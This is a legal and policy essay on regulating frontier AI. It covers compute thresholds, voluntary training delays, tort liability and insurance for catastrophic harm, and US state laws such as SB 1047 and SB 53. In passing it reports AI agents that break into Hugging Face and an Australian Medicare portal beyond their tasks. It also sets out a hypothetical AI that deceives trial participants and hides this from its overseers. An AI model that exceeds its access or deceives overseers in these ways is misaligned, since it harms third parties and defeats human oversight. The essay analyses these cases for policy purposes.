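Article 51 decides which models count as having systemic risk. It presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer does with decimal numbers. For most language models, a good approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that it uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in training, called tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ and fall above it.

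A computing threshold resembles an abstract endangerment rule, which presumes danger from something officials can measure. A driver over the alcohol limit may be able to drive safely, and a model over the computing threshold may be harmless, but the rule still applies. Developers also know in advance whether it will apply to them, because they plan their computing before training begins.

Crossing the threshold has much milder consequences than drink-driving, because it is lawful and only brings extra duties. German drink-driving law does not let a driver argue that the road was empty, but a developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, has no systemic risk, provided it supplies the evidence.

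The threshold is also weaker than an alcohol limit because regulators have no equivalent of crash statistics for AI disasters to show where it should be. The amount of computing predicts a model's general ability fairly well, but general ability is only one part of what makes a model dangerous.

The computing needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had been halving about every eight months. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If the trend has continued, a developer in December 2026 could match the performance of a 10²⁵ model from that time with about 4 × 10²³ operations, one twenty-third as many, and so stay below the threshold.

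DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was an early example of this. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The company then used V3 to build R1, a model that Winter and Bullock call state of the art for January 2025.

Some dangers have little to do with training a large general model. A small model trained only on viral genomes may not count as general-purpose. A model can also improve after training if users give it more time and better tools, as Mythos 5.1 did when designing RNA sequences. But the threshold still covers a large model whose developer carefully removed virology from the training data.

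Winter and Bullock would let a regulatory agency define frontier models, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The EU already does some of this, since the Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it. But the Act regulates models rather than companies, and Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear when a modified model becomes a new one subject to its own requirements.

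Even a poor threshold can be useful for deciding whom to test, because a positive result is more likely to be correct among frontier models. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some evaluations and paperwork. That burden is tolerable, but it would not be tolerable to imprison someone because a model exceeded the same threshold.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 explains why regulators rely on such rough measures. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and possible remedies arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but people may suffer while governments wait for good evidence. The report calls this the evidence dilemma. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is an example. It tested the leading models of mid-2025, but its results appeared in 2026,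 after developers had moved on to stronger ones.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) calls for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence and proposes ways to produce more of it, including testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harm, and legal protection for independent researchers. Supporters of this approach can point to rules that became outdated because legislators guessed wrong. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

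*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responds to calls for evidence-based policy by arguing that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for doing nothing. It compares this to the way tobacco and oil companies kept asking for more research while their products harmed people. The existing evidence is also lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. The paper recommends starting with rules that produce information, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

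Both groups want governments to collect evidence by law. They differ mainly in whether they worry more about bad rules or about delay. A duty to test is easy to defend on either view, because the state can require testing without first proving that a model is dangerous. The harder choice is whether to let a developer release a model when the tests are inconclusive.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that, in the meantime, governments set broad principles, such as that developers must keep frontier AI safe and secure, and closely supervise how companies apply them. Regulators would write more specific rules as they learned more. The advice depends on disputable assumptions, such as that developers know best how to improve safety practices and can cope with uncertain rules. Duties this broad, like Italy's offence, would be a poor basis for sending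 anyone to prison.

### Preparing to act later

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" takes this further. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on the ability to regulate well if they need to. They would require companies to report test results, have auditors check those reports, protect employees who disclose dangers, and hire people who can evaluate models. Winter and Bullock also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain capability.

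They expect little harm to innovation. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They accept a large cost to taxpayers because they think even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important invention would justify the money. This argument applies precautionary reasoning to public budgets instead of to developers.

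Winter and Bullock's strongest argument is that recruiting experts and building secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late to respond sensibly. But being well informed is not enough if nobody has the legal power to act. They themselves note that releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, without warning, would probably have been lawful. A regulator that learned of such a plan would need authority to delay the release, because it could no longer do so once the weights were public.

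### Banning capabilities or superintelligence

Some people want to prohibit certain AI behavior now. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. Two of these were that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

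Such a ban is hard to enforce at the moment the capability appears, because the developer may not have noticed it and would again have a reason not to test. It would work better as a ban on keeping the capability without safeguards once the developer has found it or should have.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a broader proposal in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. This applies the strong precautionary principle, but requires scientific consensus instead of proof from the developer.

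Superintelligence fits Sunstein's version better than biological weapons do, because people can describe the catastrophe but have no past cases from which to estimate its probability. It fits Gardiner's conditions less well, since supporters expect enormous benefits. Winter and Bullock add that AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They doubt that a ban in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing AI.

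Nobody can test a model for superintelligence before training it, so a ban has to limit something measurable, such as the computing used in training. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Because better methods would let developers do more with less computing, the draft would also restrict research into those methods. Some scientists would then be committing a crime or breaching regulations by pursuing their ideas, which is a far heavier burden than having a product delayed.

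In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, so that the world has the option of gaining time. They don't ask anyone to use those tools yet.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment. The delay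 is voluntary, but it is purely precautionary, since nobody had shown that the unbuilt model would be dangerous.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

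The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of the six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

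Waiting periods cause longer delays in these models. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up as AI improved, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself, and they measure only the length of the delay. If Anthropic fixes a serious weakness in its security during the six weeks, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

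Critics want far more. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China, because he thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided he had been too generous, because 14 days hardly slowed the car at all.

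Voluntary delays also depend on what competitors do. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is also why a company might not risk a longer delay. In September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026), in a comment on earlier temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic could still resume training in January before finishing the improvements, and it would not need a regulator's approval.

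## Tort liability, which waits for harm

A state can rely on tort liability instead of telling a developer when it may train or release a model. A developer that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to be careful beforehand.

### How a future lawsuit affects a decision today

Suppose a bus company has a one in ten chance each year of a brake failure that would cost the victims $1 million. If the company has to pay for such accidents, it can expect to lose $100,000 a year. Better brakes that halve the chance would save it $50,000 a year. If they cost $30,000 a year, the company will buy them, even though no accident has happened and no inspector has told it to.

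The company has this incentive under both main rules of tort law. Under strict liability, it pays for every brake failure. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, but a court would probably think it unreasonable to save $30,000 at an expected cost of $50,000 to other people.

A court can find a company at fault even if it followed common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that went to sea without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer that skipped a cheap safety test could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

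Supporters of deterrence, including Anthropic in 2024, like that the state does not have to decide in advance which precautions are best. The developer chooses the precautions and pays if it chooses wrongly.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when tort liability works better than regulation. He considered who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

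Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on liability. But developers know less than intelligence agencies do about who is trying to build a weapon. Liability can also discourage testing, as criminal law can, because plaintiffs can use a worrying test report as evidence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this effect is especially disturbing with AI, because society relies on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

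The second consideration, ability to pay, counts heavily against liability, because the worst disasters would cost more than any developer owns.

The third also favours regulation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never discover that the thief used AI, let alone whose AI it was. Ramakrishnan adds that a company selling access to a model can log how people use it, but a developer has no such logs for a model that people download. Victims would therefore find it harder to prove that an attacker had used a downloaded model, so liability could reward developers for offering models for download, the riskier kind of release.

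Many victims will also live in a different country from the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the dispute raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and whose law they should apply.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. This argument is strong when there are millions of drivers to inspect, but much weaker for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies develop it and a trial about a model's part in an epidemic could take years.

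Most of these considerations favour regulating frontier AI, but liability is still useful. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both is generally best. A regulator knows too little to set perfect rules, and liability gives too weak an incentive to companies that might escape a lawsuit or run out of money.

### When the harm is larger than the company

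Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The developer can lose at most its $50 billion, however much harm it causes.

| | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| The developer | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

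A safeguard that costs $200 million would gain society $500 million a year but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer declines it. The developer would have to be worth $400 billion to break even on the safeguard.

The incentive is even weaker for measures that would make a disaster smaller but no less likely. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would spare society an expected $900 million a year, but it would save the developer nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this point in Noema about a system that kills a million people. Once damages would exceed everything the company has, he argues, it has no financial reason to avoid making the disaster worse.

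Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability in this situation, because a careful developer may owe no damages. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. The table uses his figures to calculate the average cost of each choice, including the cost of the programme. The negligence column assumes that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

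| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

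The developer would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, and if the court required it, the developer would do better to buy the basic programme, at an average cost of $60 million, and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps only if the court's standard is cheap enough to be worth meeting, or if the developer thinks each extra precaution will improve its chances with a jury.

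Ramakrishnan also worries that after a disaster, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment might take even bigger risks before the trial, in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

Weil (2024) believes that changes to tort law could solve much of this problem. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* compares AI risk with pollution, since in both cases a company's activities can harm other people. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they can measure them, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. The risk from AI is hard to measure in advance, but the harm is often easier to trace afterwards, so Weil would make developers pay through the courts.

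Weil (2025) would start with strict liability, because he thinks courts consider too little in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he writes in *The Case for AI Liability*, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone else. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the model at all. A strictly liable developer would pay for the harm whether or not it had used those techniques, so it would have a reason to invent better ones.

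Strict liability alone does not solve the insolvency problem, so Weil would add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. He wants courts to award them when a small accident shows that the developer was risking a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures others into taking part and hides this from the people in charge. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive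 another $20 million.

That sum would fully reflect the risk only if a small failure were certain to expose the system first. If the chance of such a failure were one in ten, a developer deciding whether to use the system would expect to pay only $200 million for risking a catastrophe. An award of $20 billion would correct this, but it might bankrupt the developer.

American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil wants them to drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to 1.

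An older case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), helps him more. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because TXO's scheme could have done much more harm. The main opinion gave the example of a man who fires into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. But TXO had acted in bad faith, so the case gives less support for large awards against a developer that was merely careless or unlucky.

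Weil acknowledges that his plan depends on warning shots, smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. If developers think they are unlikely to have one before a catastrophe, the threat of punitive damages won't change their behavior much. The plan would also do little about a model that a foreign government steals, or about election interference, where no particular person has suffered a loss that a court could compensate.

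### Tort as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a smaller role. They would use it to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI properly, and afterwards to encourage developers to do more than the rules require. They like that courts can consider new technology case by case, and that many courts are harder to lobby than one agency.

One objection to relying on tort liability is that its deterrent effect depends on each developer's own opinion of the danger. Suppose five companies build equally dangerous models and four of them recognise this. The fifth, which wrongly thinks its model is safe, will expect few lawsuits and release it first. A regulation requiring all five to take the same precautions would restrain the overconfident company too.

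Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the danger, earlier and with less evidence. A jury can at least study how a particular system failed. He adds that regulators can require only the precautions they know about, and nobody yet knows how to make extremely capable AI safe.

That is a good reason not to rely on detailed regulations alone, but a jury gets its better evidence only after the accident. That evidence can help set damages for a clinical trial that went wrong, but it can't help prevent the first epidemic. Weil's argument is also weaker against a duty to test, since testing is meant to give everyone better evidence before release.

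In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks in advance, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

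Within tort law, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to Weil's strict liability. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though its model had only taught programming well.

His broader objection is that developers would bear all of a model's costs but receive only part of its benefits. A good answer about safe doses of a common medicine might protect the user's health, but it earns the developer almost nothing extra. If the developer must also pay whenever someone uses such an answer for self-harm, it has a strong reason to make the model refuse these questions. Under negligence, it would pay only if answering was unreasonable.

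Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits and still make developers pay for the harm. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a research grant would not change the developer's decision about the medicine question. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answer, and any government would find such a scheme hard to run.

They also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that a victim could not win if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that not releasing the model is itself a precaution. He cites Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, who said in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they shouldn't play there at all. A Pennsylvania court has also held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug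 too harmful for anyone to use. These examples answer Weil's argument, although judges may still be reluctant to second-guess the release of a product that millions of people find useful.

Proving carelessness could still be expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests that if a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a suicidal user, a jury should be free to infer, without further evidence, that the developer was negligent. One sign of a malfunction would be conduct that would be a crime or a serious deliberate wrong if a person did it.

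This is close to a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that Weil supports and helped design. The bill is meant for cases such as an AI agent that steals people's identities after a user asks it to start an internet business. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The main difference is that under Ramakrishnan's rule, a developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had been careful. Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore disagree about misbehaving agents mainly over who should bear the loss when an agent causes harm despite its developer's care. They disagree much more about harm that people do with a model that works as intended.

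European law will soon be stricter on some of these cases. The EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but its member states must apply a revised product liability directive by 9 December 2026. Under that directive, software counts as a product, and its maker is liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of negligence. American courts have also begun to treat some software as a product. Ramakrishnan warns that product liability covers only things that a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply to a stolen model or to one that caused damage while its developer was using it internally.

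### Whether advanced AI is like dynamite

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. These activities remain very risky even when everyone is careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI as one of them.

Porcaro was writing in July, shortly after a model that OpenAI was testing with few safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro writes that under strict liability, a jury would not have to read the latest research to decide what careful testing would have involved.

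Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally used this doctrine for injuries and damaged property, not stolen data. Ramakrishnan raises further difficulties. Courts have refused to apply it to people who sell guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. An influential summary of American tort law also excludes any activity in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. Courts would also find it hard to decide which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably would, but the answer is less clear for one that finds flaws in complicated software, because defenders need that ability too.

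OpenAI was running the model itself in the Hugging Face breach, so the comparison with gun sellers does not fit. OpenAI was more like a quarry company setting off its own dynamite than a shop selling it. Testing frontier models for hacking skills is also still uncommon, since only a few companies do it. The doctrine would therefore fit dangerous internal testing better than it fits releasing a model to the public, and a court could apply it to testing without deciding whether it covers release.

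### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. An overconfident developer would have to convince a more sceptical insurer that its model was safe, and would start paying for the risk as soon as it deployed the model.

For the $50 billion developer, an insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion a year. The safeguard would reduce the premium by about $500 million, so the developer would spend $200 million on it. But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion. If the policy covered only $100 billion, the safeguard would reduce the premium by about $50 million, and the developer would decline it again.

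Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a coverage limit and might find AI catastrophes too uncertain to insure. Tran reports that insurers have begun to offer policies for losses from chatbot errors, but these losses are much easier to price than those from an epidemic.

Weil says that if no insurer would sell a developer the required cover, the developer could not deploy its model unless its investors put up enough money instead. Compulsory insurance would then work much like a licence, with an insurance company deciding who gets one. This may be a good arrangement, since an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. But it gives up one of the main attractions of liability, that developers can act without asking anyone first.

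The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with an earlier uninsurable risk, nuclear accidents, by requiring nuclear power companies to carry insurance and capping their liability. The cap helps ensure that victims of a smaller accident get paid quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit the damage a reactor can do. Weil thinks the Act would be a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe enough that the public can reasonably accept the remaining risk, but they don't know how to do this for AI, and a cap would reduce the developer's incentive to find out.

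### Why being at risk is rarely enough to sue

Tort law would not have to wait for harm if people could claim damages for the risk itself, but American courts rarely allow this. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The class that sued had 8,185 members, but the agency had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them.

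The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court for the false labels. They had been at risk of losing a loan or a job, but no business had seen their reports. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. A serious and imminent risk can still justify an injunction, and state courts have their own rules about who may sue.

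John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend a similar limit in *Unrealized Torts* (2002). They argue that negligence law protects people from careless injury but gives them no general right to damages for being put in danger. On their view, a reckless driver who has not yet injured anyone may deserve a fine but does not owe compensation to the people he endangered.

Paying people for risk would largely avoid the insolvency problem. Suppose a model exposes 300 million people to a one in ten million chance of death each year, and a court values a life at $10 million. Each person would be owed $1 a year, and the developer could afford the total of $300 million. If it instead had to pay damages after a catastrophe killed all 300 million people, it would owe far more than it could pay.

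But a dollar does not help someone who later dies, and that person's family would already have received its share of the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the probability of harm, and for AI that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If a legislature trusted such an estimate, it could tax the developer $300 million, which would cost far less than having 300 million people sue for a dollar each.

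Medical monitoring is a partial exception. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), a New Jersey town's landfill had contaminated residents' well water with toxic chemicals. The state's supreme court refused to compensate them for their increased risk of disease, because nobody could measure it. But it allowed them about $8 million for regular medical tests, since they needed the tests whether or not they ever fell ill. Other American states are divided on such claims.

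If thieves stole a model that was very good at hacking, a hospital could make a similar argument, because it might have to pay at once to check its computers even if nobody had attacked them. A court might hesitate, though, because the residents had drunk the contaminated water, whereas every organisation with a computer could say that the theft had put it at risk. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

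### A test of Weil's plan in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The site publishes statistics, but the agent also reached non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

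Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) explains that the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through a public reporting page, without a password. It reached four government systems. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face breach, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His own government did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

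This looks like the kind of warning shot that Weil's plan depends on. The harm was small, nobody had asked the agent to break in, and a similar agent might do much worse elsewhere. But a court could award punitive damages only on top of an ordinary claim. Ramakrishnan thinks American courts would have to create a new duty of care, borrowed from computer crime law, before a developer could be liable in negligence for an intrusion like this. Australian courts reserve punitive damages mainly for deliberate wrongdoing, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted the agent to break in.

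If legislatures removed those obstacles, the jury would have to estimate what catastrophe OpenAI had risked. Suppose the jury decided that the worst realistic outcome was an attack on essential services costing $100 billion.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Punitive damages | Multiple of the $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 100 |

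The breach shows that the agent could get into a badly protected server and would do so in the course of routine research, but it does not show which row is right. It is some evidence that the agent might also break into a power company's network, but very little evidence that it would then cut off the electricity. The jury would want to know how many similar tasks OpenAI's agents had completed without breaking in anywhere, and OpenAI would have most of that information. Weil is right that a regulator would face the same uncertainty, but it could order better containment and more tests, while a jury would have to choose a figure.

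A more serious problem is that Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. If a report could lead to $100 million in punitive damages, the next developer might search less thoroughly or keep fewer records. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, which would help if the victim eventually found out. If no victim notices a breach, someone outside the company would need the power to inspect its logs. A regulator could have that power before anyone had a reason to sue.

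## American frontier AI laws and bills compared by what triggers them

A regulator that can inspect a developer's logs also needs a rule about when it may act on what it finds. American legislators have argued over that rule since 2024. Three states have agreed to penalise developers that hide or misdescribe their safety practices, but nobody has settled when the government may block a model because it is dangerous.

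### The fight over SB 1047

The debate began in California with SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Under the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed that June, a developer would have had to protect such a model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan, all before training it. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If the risk was still unreasonable after training, the developer could not have released the model or used it commercially.

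The attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules even if nobody had been harmed. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion could have owed $100 million for a first violation, well above the $54 million needed to make skipping tests unprofitable in the earlier example. A court could have ordered a shutdown only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

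Anthropic (2024) objected to this "broad pre-harm enforcement" in a letter of 23 July. It wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only if a developer had failed to write, publish or follow a safety plan or had made materially false statements about it, or if there were "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". Each developer would decide what went into its plan. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

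Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a new state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also asked legislators to remove references to criminal penalties and perjury.

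This is a good argument against detailed safety standards. It is weaker against a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because the developer can still choose which precautions to take. Anthropic added that deterrence should appeal to sceptics because they could decline, "at their own peril", to guard against risks they didn't believe in, but most of the peril would fall on other people.

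Supporters thought the bill asked for very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the required risk assessments resembled those developers already claimed to do, and called the bill "the bare minimum" Californians should expect. Its analysis opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. In August, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig urged California to pass the bill, which they considered light-touch for the size of the risk.

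Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's changes that month. They dropped the new agency and the perjury provisions, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the final text, the state could fine a developer only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred.

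That remaining power was easier to defend than the fines had been, since an injunction does not condemn the developer.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to using a model's size and cost to decide whether the law covered it. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He thought the law should consider whether people were using AI in risky settings or for important decisions.

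He was right that a cost threshold, like the EU's computing threshold, misses some dangerous models. But his preference for regulating AI by the setting it is used in suits a biased hiring system better than a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, because once that model's weights are public, it is dangerous wherever someone runs it.

### State laws against silence and false statements

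Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the ban on dangerous releases and became law in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

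California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, without having to prove that any model was dangerous, if the developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own published framework. The statute excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

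Danger still determines what a developer has to write about. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out certain serious acts, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight.

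Under this law, the developer with the weapon-capable model could release it after publishing an honest summary of the danger, unless its own framework ruled that out. It could also store the weights with mediocre security if it had never promised better. Anthropic warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval.

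SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state would learn something about a model that might misbehave inside the company, but it could not order the company to stop using it.

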